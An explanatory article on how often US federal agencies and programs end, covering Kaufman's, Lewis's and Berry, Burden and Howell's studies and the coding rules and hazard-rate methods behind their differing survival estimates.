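# How rarely government agencies and programs are terminated

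## What counts as the end of an agency or a program?

The modern debate over how often governments close organisations and spending programs dates from 1976, when the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman published *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Since then, researchers in America and Europe have counted closures, estimated how long public bodies last and studied what affects this. Their counts differ widely, partly because they define the end of a public body differently.

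An *agency* is a named government organisation with its own staff and tasks, such as a bureau, a commission or an office. A *program* is a funded activity that a law or an executive order sets up and an agency runs. It can move from one agency to another. A *function* is a task, such as regulating railways, and it can continue after the agency that performed it has closed.

Some of these are harder to end than others. The policy scholar Peter deLeon distinguished between them in a 1970s RAND paper, *Public policy termination*. *What Happens after Program Termination?* (Krause, Yi and Feiock, 2014) summarises his ranking: functions are the broadest and the hardest to end completely, programs are the narrowest and the easiest, and organisations and policies fall in between. A government can therefore close an agency and still do nearly everything the agency did.

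### Three cases from 1995

In 1995 a new Republican majority took over the US Congress after promising voters to cut government. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, tried to eliminate three federal departments and hundreds of programs and subsidies (Osborne and Plastrik 1997, *Clearing the Decks*). The departments survived, but several smaller bodies were closed, and three of these cases show how widely the meaning of "closed" can vary.

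A wave of mining disasters prompted the creation of the Bureau of Mines in 1910. By the 1990s it also did research on extracting and processing minerals and published data on more than 100 mineral commodities. Congress voted to close it in September 1995. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior, the bureau's parent department, almost $100 million of the bureau's programs, 66 percent of the total, stopped and about 1,000 employees lost their jobs. Murphy's *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines* gives a higher count of about 1,200 dismissals, with another 600 people reassigned to other agencies.

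Murphy, who worked at one of the research centres that were transferred, traced what happened to each unit of the bureau. Six research centres, two field centres and the Washington headquarters closed. The Geological Survey took over much of the work on mineral statistics, and the Bureau of Land Management took over the helium program and the assessment of mineral land in Alaska. Research on miners' health and safety went temporarily to the Department of Energy and then, in fiscal year 1997, permanently to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The agency disappeared and most of its activity stopped, but its work on mine safety, the purpose for which it was created, continued.

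The Interior Department formed the National Biological Service in 1993 from the biological research of its bureaus. A congressional spending law merged it into the US Geological Survey on 1 October 1996. Fenn (2004), in *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay*, recalls that almost 1,600 employees transferred that day. LTER, a network of ecological researchers, described the service as both "officially gone" and "reborn" in consecutive sentences.

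Both descriptions are fair. USGS's *History* of its biology program begins with an ornithology office that opened in the Department of Agriculture in 1885. That office became a division, then a bureau, then part of the Fish and Wildlife Service, then the National Biological Service, then a division of the Geological Survey. The USGS set up a new Ecosystems Mission Area in 2010, which makes eight names or homes in 125 years. Someone who counts organisations would find several endings in this history, even though the work never stopped.

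Two laws ended the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator of railways and trucking. The first, a spending act, provided no money for the commission from 31 December 1995, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 104-176* (1995). The second, the U.S. Congress' *ICC Termination Act of 1995* (1995), formally abolished it the next day. Some functions ended, the remaining trucking functions went to the Department of Transportation, and the remaining railway functions went to the Surface Transportation Board, a new body inside that department, according to the board's *ICC Information*. The act also transferred the staff, property and records along with the functions they had served. President Clinton had asked for the commission's termination but was not satisfied with the result. In *Statement on Signing the ICC Termination Act of 1995*, Clinton (1995) complained, "While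 it eliminates the ICC, it creates a new independent agency."

Counts of terminated agencies differ even for a single year. Osborne and Plastrik count the Interstate Commerce Commission as the only agency that Congress eliminated in its 1995 session. Lewis's statistical study of federal agencies, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), also names the Bureau of Mines, the Office of Technology Assessment and, "arguably", the National Biological Service.

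### A scale of outcomes

It helps to lay the possibilities out from the slightest change to the most complete.

1. **Renaming.** The government changes the name and leaves the rest alone.
2. **Transfer whole.** The agency moves to a new place in the government with its staff and tasks intact.
3. **Merger or split.** Two bodies become one, or one becomes several, as when the National Biological Service joined the Geological Survey.
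4. **Loss of staff or money while the legal shell remains.** The law that created the agency stands, but hardly anyone is left to carry it out.
5. **Abolition with functions moved.** The legislature dissolves the agency and gives its work to another, as it did with the ICC's railway cases.
6. **Abolition with functions ended.** The agency closes and its work stops.

Cases in the middle of the scale are hard to count. If Congress had passed only the spending act in 1995, the ICC would have ended up in the fourth position, with duties still required by law but no money to perform them, and official lists of abolished agencies might never have mentioned it. A single closure can also fall into two positions. About two thirds of the Bureau of Mines, measured by budget, belongs at the bottom of the scale, and most of the remaining third belongs one step higher.

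*Restructuring* is the general word for a merger, split or transfer that changes an agency or program without ending its function. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who studied federal programs, call it "mutation".

### Coding rules

A researcher classifying several hundred agencies cannot debate each case, so they need a coding rule, a test that sorts each event into "ended" or "still going". Lewis based his on the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's official handbook, which has an appendix of all agencies terminated since 1933. He removed agencies that had only changed their names or had moved whole into a larger agency, and counted the rest as terminated. Some of these had disappeared completely, along with their functions. Others had changed name, location and function at the same time, and in Lewis's view such an agency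 "has lost its organizational identity" even if its personnel and some of its functions persist.

Lewis uses the same test to decide whether an agency is new. He counts the National Archives and Records Service, created in 1949, as new because it had a new name, location and responsibilities, even though much of it came from an older archives agency. He does not count the Social Security Administration as new when it became independent in 1994 because it kept its name, although it also took on some new responsibilities.

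He excludes advisory bodies, research institutions and anything too small for the handbook. His data include the Office of Economic Opportunity, a large part of President Johnson's War on Poverty, but not Learn and Serve America, because it was a program run through another agency. He also counts only agencies created since 1946, so the Bureau of Mines and the ICC, two of his best examples of agencies that were not immortal, are too old to appear in his statistics.

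In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) used the same handbook to follow the organisations that the US government created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, though they defined termination differently. They counted every merger and every split as a termination, but not a change in an organisation's name and some of its functions. When in doubt, they checked whether the handbook's entry had a new name, a different organisation chart and new leadership.

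Berry, Burden and Howell are much stricter, counting a program as dead only if it continues in no other form. They treat a program that survives inside another one as mutated. At the opposite extreme, Greasley and Hanretty, who studied British agencies, treat even a change of name as a termination. Under that definition, the US and UK AI safety institutes, which their governments renamed in 2025, would already have ended once.

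The table below applies three of these rules to the cases above. Berry, Burden and Howell wrote their rule for programs, so the last column extends it to agencies.

| Case | Lewis | Boin and colleagues | Berry, Burden and Howell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration becomes independent, name kept | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| National Biological Service joins the Geological Survey | Doubtful: new name and location, much the same function | Ended | Continues |
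| ICC abolished, railway work moved to a new board | Ended | Ended | Continues in part |
| Bureau of Mines abolished, most programs stopped | Ended | Ended | Mostly ended |

The National Biological Service row shows that the rules do not simply run from lenient to strict. Lewis's rule is lenient in some ways, since an agency can count as terminated while its people and part of its work carry on, but it leaves this case open, while the merger rule of Boin and colleagues settles it. Nobody can therefore convert one researcher's total into another's by adding or subtracting a fixed share.

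### The objection to "life" and "death"

Some researchers think the metaphor of life and death suits public organisations poorly. In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve studies of how public organisations survive. They point out that Kaufman took the language of mortality from biology, and that business research also uses it, with better reason. A firm is, roughly, in business or not. Politicians constantly reorganise public bodies, and it is unclear whether a body that has lost its name, its department and half its tasks still exists.

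The review orders the twelve studies by how much an agency can change before each study counts it as ended. Researchers who explain survival by an organisation's own characteristics tend to choose definitions under which organisations look stable, while those interested in how politicians control the bureaucracy tend to count every intervention. In 1998, for example, the Dutch government changed the name of its air traffic agency from "security" to "control", in keeping with its increasingly European role. A student of political control would see this as a significant act, and arguably the end of the agency's previous form, but a student of institutions would see little significance in it. The encyclopedia entry *Organizational Demography* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) gives the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which began with flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric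 power and ran nuclear plants fifty years later. A student of institutions would see one organisation that adapted, while a student of political control would count several.

If researchers' rules for what counts as termination depend on the theories they want to test, then the share of agencies they count as terminated (between 37 and 75 percent across the reviewed studies) partly reflects their interests.

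Kuipers and colleagues propose replacing the binary with a record of *transitions*: every change of name, parent department, level or legal status, and every merger, split and abolition. Researchers who consider name changes trivial can exclude them and still use the same data. Some researchers have taken up the idea. Carroll, Bertels and colleagues (2020), in *Between life and death*, present a method for collecting such event histories for public organisations. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, treats the three outcomes in the title as competing risks, meaning that an agency faces a separate chance of each.

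The transitions approach clearly makes studies easier to compare, but it still requires judgement. In their encyclopedia entry, Kuipers and colleagues define termination as full abolition, merger or a split into new autonomous bodies, and count absorption by another organisation as only a transition. The end of the National Biological Service could count as either a merger or an absorption. Fenn writes "merged", but the Geological Survey kept its name and its director. Kuipers and colleagues quote a rule that the researcher Sun Park applied, which counts both partners in a merger as terminated and the result as new. Taken literally, it would mean that the Geological Survey, founded in 1879, also ended in 1996, although it still exists. Other researchers avoid this problem by asking which partner was dominant, which also requires judgement. Measuring how rarely public bodies end therefore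 still requires a rule for what counts as an ending, and a percentage given without that rule is almost meaningless.

### Hazard, survival and half-life

Totals are also hard to compare because studies cover different lengths of time, a problem that a shared definition of termination would not solve. In the table that Kuipers and colleagues compiled, two studies have almost the same share of terminations, 75 and 72 percent, but the first covers about seventy years and the second covers 23. The average annual shares are 1.0 and 3.1 percent.

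Simple division is still a crude measure, because it ignores the fact that fewer bodies remain to be closed as time goes on. Researchers therefore use the *hazard rate*, the chance that something still alive ends in the next period, usually a year. Lewis gives the standard definition, for an agency of age t:

h(t) = the limit, as Δt shrinks to zero, of Pr(ended by t + Δt, given alive at t) / Δt

The condition "given alive at t" excludes agencies that have already closed, so the rate refers only to those that could still close.

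Suppose there are 100 agencies and 2 percent of the remaining ones close each year. Two close in the first year, leaving 98, and slightly fewer than two close in the second. About 82 remain after 10 years and about 36 after 50 years. Subtracting two agencies every year would instead leave none after 50 years.

When the hazard rate h stays constant, a short formula gives the *survival probability*, the chance that an agency lasts at least t years:

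S(t) = exp(−ht)

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. With h = 0.02 the formula gives exp(−0.2) = 0.819 after 10 years and exp(−1) = 0.368 after 50. (That is about 37 survivors after 50 years, where the example had 36. The example closes agencies once a year, and the formula spreads the closures through the year.)

The *half-life* is the time in which half of a group would end if the rate stayed constant. Setting S(t) to 0.5 and solving for t gives:

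half-life = 0.693 / h

The half-life of the 100 invented agencies is 0.693 / 0.02, or about 35 years. If a second group closes at 4 percent a year, its *hazard ratio* relative to the first is 2, its half-life is about 17 years, and only about 14 of every 100 survive for 50 years. A change of coding rule can have the same effect. If counting mergers as endings doubles the annual rate of endings, the calculated half-life falls by half, even though the agencies themselves have not changed.

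Real hazard rates are seldom constant, so a half-life is best read as a summary. Boin and colleagues studied 63 New Deal organisations that existed for a combined 1,854 years. By the end of 2007, 47 of them had ended, an average of about 2.5 endings per 100 organisation-years. If the rate were constant, that would imply a half-life of 27 years. But more than half of the organisations had ended within 12 years, and the rate of endings was much lower after about 20 years.

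The other 16 organisations were still operating when the study stopped, so their full lifespans are unknown, which is called *censoring*. For example, an agency created in 1990 and still open when Lewis ended his observations in December 1997 is known only to have lasted at least seven years. Dropping such agencies from the data would make lifespans look too short, because the surviving agencies tend to be the ones that last longer. Treating 1997 as the year they closed would also understate lifespans. Survival methods instead use each agency for the years in which it was observed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1972 and closed in 1995, adds 23 yearly observations to Lewis's data, while a surviving agency adds one for every year up to the cut-off but no termination.

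In his models, Lewis assumes that every agency that survived to the end of his data will close eventually. Some may never do so, and he admits that he can do little about this problem. To see how much it mattered, he reran his analysis as if the survivors had lasted another 10, 30, 50 and 100 years. The estimated effects of an agency's fixed characteristics became smaller but stayed statistically significant.

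## Are government agencies nearly immortal?

American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s mostly thought that an agency, once created, was very hard to get rid of because it had allies who would defend it. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, trace this argument to 1950, when Herbert Simon and his co-authors wrote that each agency looks to legislators, clients and other interested groups for "the power it needs to carry on its program and survive". For example, if an agency that pays farm subsidies were closed, farmers would lose money and complain to their members of Congress.

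The economist Anthony Downs wrote in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die." Ties with clients take years to build, so each year that passes should make an agency harder to close. The political scientist Theodore Lowi agreed, and added that an agency's own resources help it survive. Carpenter and Lewis express the claim in terms of hazard rates, with the chance of termination highest straight after an agency's creation and falling from then on. On this view, new agencies may be quite fragile, and only those that survive their early years become close to permanent.

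Closing an agency also costs money, which helps the ones that already exist. The government has to pay severance and unused leave, help employees find other work, and often buy off the agency's supporters with spending elsewhere. In 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of the department's programs would carry on under any arrangement, and that breaking it up would raise costs at first and save little later. O'Leary cited a Congressional Budget Office study of a similar plan from the Reagan years, which put the savings at only $3.5 million. A secretary defending her own department is hardly a neutral witness. But Carpenter and Lewis found much the same view among researchers, one of whom, Robert Behn, advised anyone trying to close an agency to accept higher spending in the short run. (They also note that very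 few people had actually measured the savings.)

In 1976 Jimmy Carter was running for president on a promise to cut "1,900 federal agencies to 200 at most". Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes how one of them, the Federal Energy Administration, survived that spring. Its officials thought it was bad luck to be the only agency up for renewal in Congress while Carter was gaining support. But the agency had entrenched itself in advance, its staff answered their critics well, and Washington Monthly concluded that it had made itself "untouchable". The next year Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy, where its work continued. Whether the episode counts for or against the idea that agencies are nearly immortal depends on whether an ending means the end of the organization or of its work.

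### Kaufman's count

Kaufman's book came out the same year. To test the belief that agencies are long-lived, he listed those that existed within the executive departments and the president's office in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973.

He had reasons to expect that most would still exist. Many agencies are established by statute, and closing them takes an act of Congress. The congressional committees that oversee an agency tend to protect it. Budgets change a little at a time, so legislators argue about this year's increase and seldom about whether the agency should exist. Employees defend their jobs, and clients and professional associations defend the service.

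Kaufman also listed hazards that agencies face. They compete with each other for money. New leaders bring different policies, and opponents who failed to stop an agency's creation get another chance to destroy it. An agency's task can also be completed or become obsolete. He wrote that agencies "expire because they make mistakes or become the victims of mistakes". Carpenter and Lewis give a later example, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loan associations. Congress abolished it in 1989, after hundreds of those associations had failed, and divided its regulatory work among three other bodies.

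Of the agencies on the 1923 list, 27 (about 15 percent) were gone by 1973. The rest had lasted through the Depression and the Second World War. Kaufman suspected that an agency's ability to adapt kept it alive, but he did not test this or any of the hazards on his list.

He also found that private companies failed at a higher rate than the agencies, but the comparison is lopsided. His agencies had all survived at least until 1923, and many were already old by then, while the business figures covered firms of every age, including those that had opened the year before. New firms fail often, so companies were bound to look worse.

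Readers disagreed about what Kaufman had concluded. Reason's *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, which reviewed his book alongside one by the economist Ludwig von Mises, read him as saying that agencies are immortal, and quoted his gloomy remark that the "only course open seems to go on as before". Lewis read him as arguing that agencies are durable but not immortal, which is closer to the evidence. Later writers cited Kaufman as having proved immortality, according to Glor (2013) in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* But Kaufman himself called his work a pilot study and admitted that his choice of agencies leaned "heavily in favor of continuity", as Boin and colleagues point out.

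### Twenty-seven out of how many?

Later researchers cite different figures from the same book for the share of agencies that had ended. Lewis reports 27 of 421, or 6 percent, as do Berry, Burden and Howell. Other researchers quote 15 percent.

The 15 percent must use the smaller base, since Kaufman's 1923 list had 175 agencies and 27 out of 175 is 15.4 percent. The figure of 421 seems to combine his 1923 and 1973 lists. Subtracting the 175 leaves 246, presumably the agencies created after 1923 that were operating in 1973. Those 246 could not have been among the dead, because Kaufman only counted them if they were still alive in 1973. Adding them to the base makes agencies look safer than his data show.

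Glor gives a third version, a mortality of 27 percent, which looks like the number of deaths with a percent sign attached.

The differences are large once the shares become yearly rates. If a constant hazard rate h leaves 84.6 percent of agencies alive after 50 years, then exp(−50h) = 0.846, and h comes to 0.0034, or 0.34 percent a year. The same calculation for the other versions gives:

| Version of Kaufman's result | Share ended in 50 years | Hazard rate per year | Half-life |
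|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 175 agencies | 15.4% | 0.34% | 207 years |
| 27 of 421 agencies | 6.4% | 0.13% | 523 years |
| 27 percent | 27% | 0.63% | 110 years |

A half-life of 207 years is slightly longer than the United States had existed when Kaufman was writing. The figure is extrapolated from 50 years of observation and shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows what "nearly immortal" means in numbers.

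### The agencies that Kaufman never saw

Lewis objects that Kaufman's method, which compares lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973, misses any agency created and closed between those years. An agency that Congress created in 1935 and closed in 1939, for example, would appear on neither list. Lewis adds that the method also leaves out every agency created and closed before 1923.

Many agencies were created after 1923 and abolished well before 1973. They include 34 of the 63 New Deal organisations that Boin and colleagues followed (54 percent), which lasted no more than 12 years. These 34 came from just four years of lawmaking, yet they outnumber the 27 terminations in Kaufman's entire study. Kaufman would have excluded some of them anyway, since only a third of the 63 were inside cabinet departments and he left out most other agencies.

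The bias would exist even if no agency had come and gone between the two dates, because a list of the agencies that exist on a given day always overrepresents long-lived ones. For example, suppose a government created two agencies every year, a fragile one with a 10 percent chance of closing in any year and a sturdy one with a 0.5 percent chance. The fragile agencies would last 10 years on average and the sturdy ones 200. In the long run, about 10 fragile and 200 sturdy agencies would exist at any time, even though the government had created equal numbers of each.

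If a researcher lists those 210 agencies and checks them again after 50 years, nearly all the fragile ones and 22 percent of the sturdy ones will have closed, a total of 54 agencies, or 26 percent. If another researcher starts with 210 *new* agencies, half of each kind, 61 percent will have closed after 50 years. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how long existing agencies last and the second how long new ones do.

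Boin and colleagues also argue that many of the agencies of 1923 performed core functions of the state, which governments rarely give up, whereas many agencies created in the twentieth century had narrower or more experimental aims. Their examples of bodies from another era include the Steamboat Inspection Service and the Bituminous Coal Commission.

The effect of Kaufman's restriction to executive departments is harder to judge. Lewis suspects that it made agencies look more durable, citing earlier work by the political scientist Kenneth Meier, who found that regulators inside cabinet departments had an easier time than independent commissions. But among the New Deal organisations, those inside a cabinet department lasted 20.6 years on average, while those outside lasted 32.3, with survivors counted up to 2007. This comparison cannot settle the question, because it covers only 63 organisations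 from one presidency and the two groups differed in other ways. Still, Kaufman would not necessarily have found many more deaths by adding the independent agencies.

### Lewis's count

To avoid these problems, Lewis listed the federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 and followed each one until it ended or the data ran out. An agency that lasted two years therefore had the same chance of being included as one that lasted fifty.

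Lewis took the agencies that had closed from the appendix to the *United States Government Manual*, the government's official handbook, and the survivors from the index to its 1996–97 edition. The appendix needed sorting because it listed terminated agencies together with agencies that had moved or changed their name, as the 2020 version, *History of Agency Organizational Changes*, still does. Besides the advisory and research bodies, Lewis left out semi-official institutions such as the Smithsonian, bodies that the United States runs jointly with other countries, and the support offices that every department has, such as its inspector general. These exclusions remove some very durable institutions and probably many short-lived committees, so it is unclear whether they raise or lower the total.

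He ended up with 426 agencies, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The other 175 were still going. (That this equals the size of Kaufman's 1923 list is a coincidence.)

Lewis reports in both the summary and the text of his article that 62 percent of the agencies ended, but his statistical tables show 251 deaths among 423 agencies, which is 59 percent. The error has spread to other work, including Glor's, which lists 262 deaths among the 423 agencies. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short summary for general readers, gives the correct 59 percent. Researchers who went back to the data found slightly lower shares, though still more than half. According to Glor, Carpenter and Lewis found 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57 percent, and Glosser and Jochim found 250 among 450, or 56 percent.

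Some agencies ended very quickly. Wilson Quarterly cites the Council on Economic Policy, which began in 1973 and was absorbed by the Economic Policy Board a year later. At least one agency ended in almost every year of the period, yet the total number kept growing because Congress and presidents created new agencies faster than they closed old ones. This growth partly explains why so many people thought agencies were permanent. Kaufman had worried that "a population of immortals" would grow to an immense size, but the number of agencies can also grow while existing ones close at a fair rate.

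Agencies probably also seem more permanent than they are because people know the old ones that still exist and forget the others. Lewis names three defunct agencies that few readers will recognise: the Grain Futures Administration, the U.S. Railroad Administration and the U.S. Shipping Board.

### Why the two rates differ

The 59 percent is not directly comparable to Kaufman's 15 percent, because the newer study tracked most of its agencies for far less than 50 years. Dividing the number of endings by the total years of observation corrects for this. The 426 agencies were observed for about 6,550 agency-years, an average of 15 years each, and 251 of them ended, which is a rate of 3.8 percent a year. At that rate, the half-life is 18 years.

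The New Deal study sits between the two in time and helps to make sense of the gap.

| | Kaufman | Boin and colleagues | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies included | Those alive in 1923, in executive departments and the president's office | Those created 1933–1936 | Those created 1946–1997 |
| End of observation | 1973 | 2007 | 1997 |
| Ended | 27 of 175 | 47 of 63 | 251 of 426 |
| Hazard rate per year | 0.34% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
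| Half-life at a constant rate | 207 years | 27 years | 18 years |

The rate for postwar agencies is about 11 times Kaufman's. The gap could come from differences in how the researchers picked agencies, the periods they studied, and what they counted as an ending.

The choice of agencies probably matters most. Like Lewis, Boin and colleagues followed organisations from birth, and their rate is more than seven times Kaufman's, although many of their organisations existed in the same decades as his. The postwar rate is only 1.5 times theirs. Even that difference may have little to do with the agencies themselves, because the New Deal organisations were followed for an average of 29 years each, nearly twice as long as the postwar ones, and the extra years came late in life, when few organisations were closing.

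The period seems to matter less, at least after 1933. Boin and colleagues compare their figure of 54 percent for early deaths with 49 percent in Lewis's data, so agencies that Roosevelt created in an emergency and agencies created in the half-century after the war disappeared at similar rates while they were young. Agencies created before 1923 are much harder to assess because no count in the table tracks them from their creation. Lewis grants that they were more likely to be established by statute and may have been more durable for that reason.

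Coding rules could also explain a good deal of the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's results. According to Glor, Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only if it and all its parts had disappeared completely, a much stricter test than Lewis's. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood recorded 2,245 creations, terminations and successions (one organisation replacing another) in the federal bureaucracy from 1933 to 1982. Glor reports that 14 percent of these events were terminations and 49 percent were successions, so counting both gives four and a half times as many endings as counting terminations alone.

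Multiplying Kaufman's rate by that figure would give about 1.5 percent a year, which would close more than half of the gap in proportional terms. This estimate is best treated as an upper limit, because Lewis did not count every succession as an ending.

These estimates overlap because Kaufman's study and the study of New Deal organisations differ in both how they selected agencies and how they coded them. Boin and colleagues counted every merger and split, so part of the apparent effect of sampling comes from the change in definition. Separating the two effects would require coding the same agencies under both rules, which cannot be done from the published totals.

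For many purposes the two rates do not conflict. None of the postwar agencies could be older than 51 when the data ended, whereas some of Kaufman's dated from the first years of the republic. The postwar rate is the better starting point for judging a new agency's prospects, because it comes from agencies followed from their first year. Kaufman's rate deserves more weight for an agency that has been running for a century. Downs and Lowi could accept both rates, since their claim was about old agencies. Whether age itself makes an agency safer needs a separate test.

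### Agencies, companies and charities

Kaufman's comparison with business rested on the idea that government organisations are unusually hard to terminate. But Starbuck (1983) argued in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations of all sorts change too little and in the wrong ways, and that nearly all of them disappear.

Glor collected 33 studies of organisational mortality to try to settle how the sectors compare. She dropped five, including Kaufman's, because they did not cover a full population or she could not calculate an average rate for them, and seven more that she considered unrepresentative or otherwise unsuitable. She then calculated a yearly mortality rate for each population in the remaining 21. The rates ran from 0.01 to 0.50 percent for non-profit organisations, 0.015 to 0.92 percent for private companies and 0.27 to 1.29 percent for government bodies, which she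 was surprised to find had the highest rates.

This would reverse Kaufman's comparison if it were right, but her method cannot support it. She calculated a yearly rate by dividing the share of organisations that had died by the length of the study, without accounting for how long each organisation had been at risk. For the postwar federal agencies, this method gives 62 percent over 51 years, or 1.2 percent a year, about a third of the rate per agency-year.

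The method also puts a ceiling on the annual death rate, and that ceiling falls as studies get longer. In one of her private populations, the newspapers of Ireland from 1800 to 1975, 897 of 1,017 papers closed. That is 88 percent, and dividing by 175 years gives 0.5 percent a year. A study of that length could never produce a figure above 0.57 percent, even if every newspaper had closed immediately. A larger share of the Irish newspapers closed than of the American agencies, yet the newspapers' calculated death rate is less than half that of the agencies. Four of the six private populations are newspapers, and three of those four studies cover 175 years or more. The government studies run from 49 to 143 years, so the measure is biased towards making the private populations look longer-lived relative to the government ones.

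Some individual entries are also odd. For American national labour unions, Glor divides a long-run mortality rate of 1.2 percent by the study's 120 years to get 0.01 percent a year, which implies a half-life of almost 7,000 years. But the 1.2 percent was very likely already a yearly rate.

Two of the three highest government figures come from Peters and Hogwood's American study and from the ministries of Norway. Both figures are the number of endings divided by the number of recorded events, which include creations and endings. Norway had 24 endings out of 33 events, so 73 percent of its recorded changes were closures. This percentage does not measure how likely a ministry was to close, because the total excludes ministries that never changed. Also, three of the ten government entries are versions of the same postwar American data.

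Glor was more cautious about the private figures than her headline result suggests, and warned readers about the number of newspapers. She also disclosed which studies she left out. One covered 155,415 new firms in Munich and Upper Bavaria from 1980 to early 1989. Most were one-person businesses, and 65 percent had closed by the end. She excluded the study because it covered a short period and included many small, young firms. Excluding it makes sense in a search for a typical rate across all ages, but removes from the comparison the kind of firm that gives business its reputation for failure.

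New federal agencies in the 1930s were more likely to survive their first decade than new small businesses in Bavaria in the 1980s. Slightly more than half of the New Deal organisations lasted ten years, according to Boin and colleagues, even with every merger counted as a death. Only 35 percent of the Bavarian firms were still registered at the end of a study lasting just over nine years, and many had opened partway through it, so their ten-year survival rate must have been lower still. A fairer comparison would use companies closer in size to a federal agency.

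## How often are programs ended?

When an agency closes, another often takes over its work, so a count of closed agencies cannot show how often governments give up a task. Programs are a better measure because a researcher can follow one from agency to agency. Suppose the government closes an office that makes grants to rural clinics and moves the grants to another department. The clinics still get their money, so someone counting programs would record at most a transfer, while someone counting agencies may record an ending.

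The test is imperfect because a government can end one program and start another that pays the same people for much the same thing. It can also keep a program going on almost no money. But when a program disappears and nothing replaces it, the government has stopped doing something.

### Two thousand programs

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracks 2,059 federal programs that began between 1971 and 2003. The programs come from the Catalog of Federal Domestic Assistance, the government's directory of grants, loans and other help that states, companies, universities and individuals could apply for. The data cover 20,159 program-years, an average of just under ten years per program.

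By the end, 197 of the programs (9.6 percent) had ended without continuing in any other form. In a program's first decade, the annual chance of ending this way was about 1 percent, and the annual chance of either ending or being restructured was 4 to 5 percent. Both chances fell as programs grew older.

Whether 1 percent a year is a lot depends on what one expected. *Matters of Life and Death*, an earlier version of the study by Berry, Burden and Howell, described program death as "commonplace". UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reported "remarkably high rates" of cuts, alterations and eliminations. Those rates are high mainly because of the restructurings. The article also quoted Howell rejecting the idea that laws are basically immortal once they pass. Anyone who believed that would be surprised by 197 deaths. But at a constant rate of 1 percent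 a year, half of programs would still exist after about 70 years, which most people would call durable.

The catalog has no entries for defence or for most of what the United States does abroad, so the 197 terminations don't include cancelled missiles or closed aid missions. It also omits tax breaks, although many of them serve the same purpose as grants. Because the catalog was a guide for applicants, it is a poor source on work that the government does with its own staff, such as writing and enforcing regulations. These gaps could bias the rate in either direction. Programs with outside recipients should be harder to end than, say, an internal research project, because the recipients will complain if the money stops. But the missing defence programs have contractors who would also complain.

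### Checking the figures

The 2010 article reports 1,056 mutations (restructurings) in its text but 858 in its table. The table also lists 197 deaths, which brings its total to 1,055, so the figure in the text is probably the number of programs that either changed or died, with an error of one. If there were 1,056 mutations in addition to the 197 deaths, the combined rate would be 6.2 percent a year instead of 5.2.

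Using the table, the two definitions give very different pictures:

| What counts as an ending | Events | Rate per program-year | Half-life at a constant rate | Ended after 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death only | 197 | 1.0% | 71 years | 18% |
| Death or mutation | 1,055 | 5.2% | 13 years | 65% |

Even the 5.2 percent is slightly too high to fit the rest of the article. If the rate is 4 to 5 percent in the first decade and lower afterwards, the average over all ages should be below 5 percent. The small gap may come from smoothing the yearly estimates, or from dividing by a total of program-years that suits one kind of event better than the other.

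The second error is more serious. Berry and colleagues state that every program will change or die within 20 years. They seem to have got this from the *cumulative hazard*, which is the yearly hazard rates added together. At 5 percent a year, the cumulative hazard reaches 1 after 20 years, and it is tempting to read a 1 as 100 percent. But a cumulative hazard isn't a probability. (It can go above 1, which no probability can.) Writing H for the cumulative hazard, the share of programs that have changed or died is:

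1 − exp(−H)

With H = 1, this is 1 − 0.368, or about 63 percent. So about 37 programs in 100 would reach age 20 in their original form, and about 82 in 100 would still exist in some form.

Peter deLeon ranked programs as easier to end than organisations. Programs end at about a quarter of the rate Lewis found for agencies if only deaths are counted, but somewhat faster than agencies if mutations are included. Lewis's definition falls between the two, because he counted some restructurings and not others. DeLeon's ranking may still be right, but comparing these totals can't confirm it.

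The hazard for a group of programs can fall with age even when no program in it becomes safer, so a falling hazard does not by itself show that age protects a program, perhaps because its recipients organise. In the invented mix from the discussion of Kaufman, half the programs are fragile, with a 10 percent chance of closing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.5 percent chance. About 5 percent of the group closes in the first year. After 20 years most of the fragile programs have gone, and the yearly rate for the remainder is below 2 percent, though each program's own risk has not changed. The reason for the fall makes no difference to predictions of how long an old program will last, but it matters to anyone who hopes that a program will become secure simply by surviving.

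### Elections, size and divided government

The theory starts from the coalition that passed a program. Its members either wanted the program or traded their votes for something else in the same bargain. Later members of Congress made no such bargain, so a program should be in more danger the less the current Congress resembles the one that enacted it. The results fit this prediction. A program's risk of termination rises when the party that held the majority at enactment loses seats.

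The clearest case is 1981, Ronald Reagan's first year as president, when program terminations rose sharply. Republicans had just taken the Senate and gained many seats in the House, and they inherited many programs that Democratic Congresses had created in the 1970s.

Research using other methods has produced similar findings. Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff and checked the answers against budget data. Presidential requests to end programs and changes of party control in Congress both affected whether programs ended. They also looked at the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the George W. Bush administration used to grade programs on their management and results. The grades did not seem to affect which programs ended. This is evidence against the view that programs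 close because they don't work, although a rating scheme run by one administration is a limited test of whether performance matters.

Larger programs last longer, according to Berry and colleagues. An obvious reason is that more money usually reaches more people in more congressional districts, so more members of Congress have something to lose. A program's prospects may also affect its size, since Congress often cuts a program's budget before ending it, and a program that Congress likes tends to grow.

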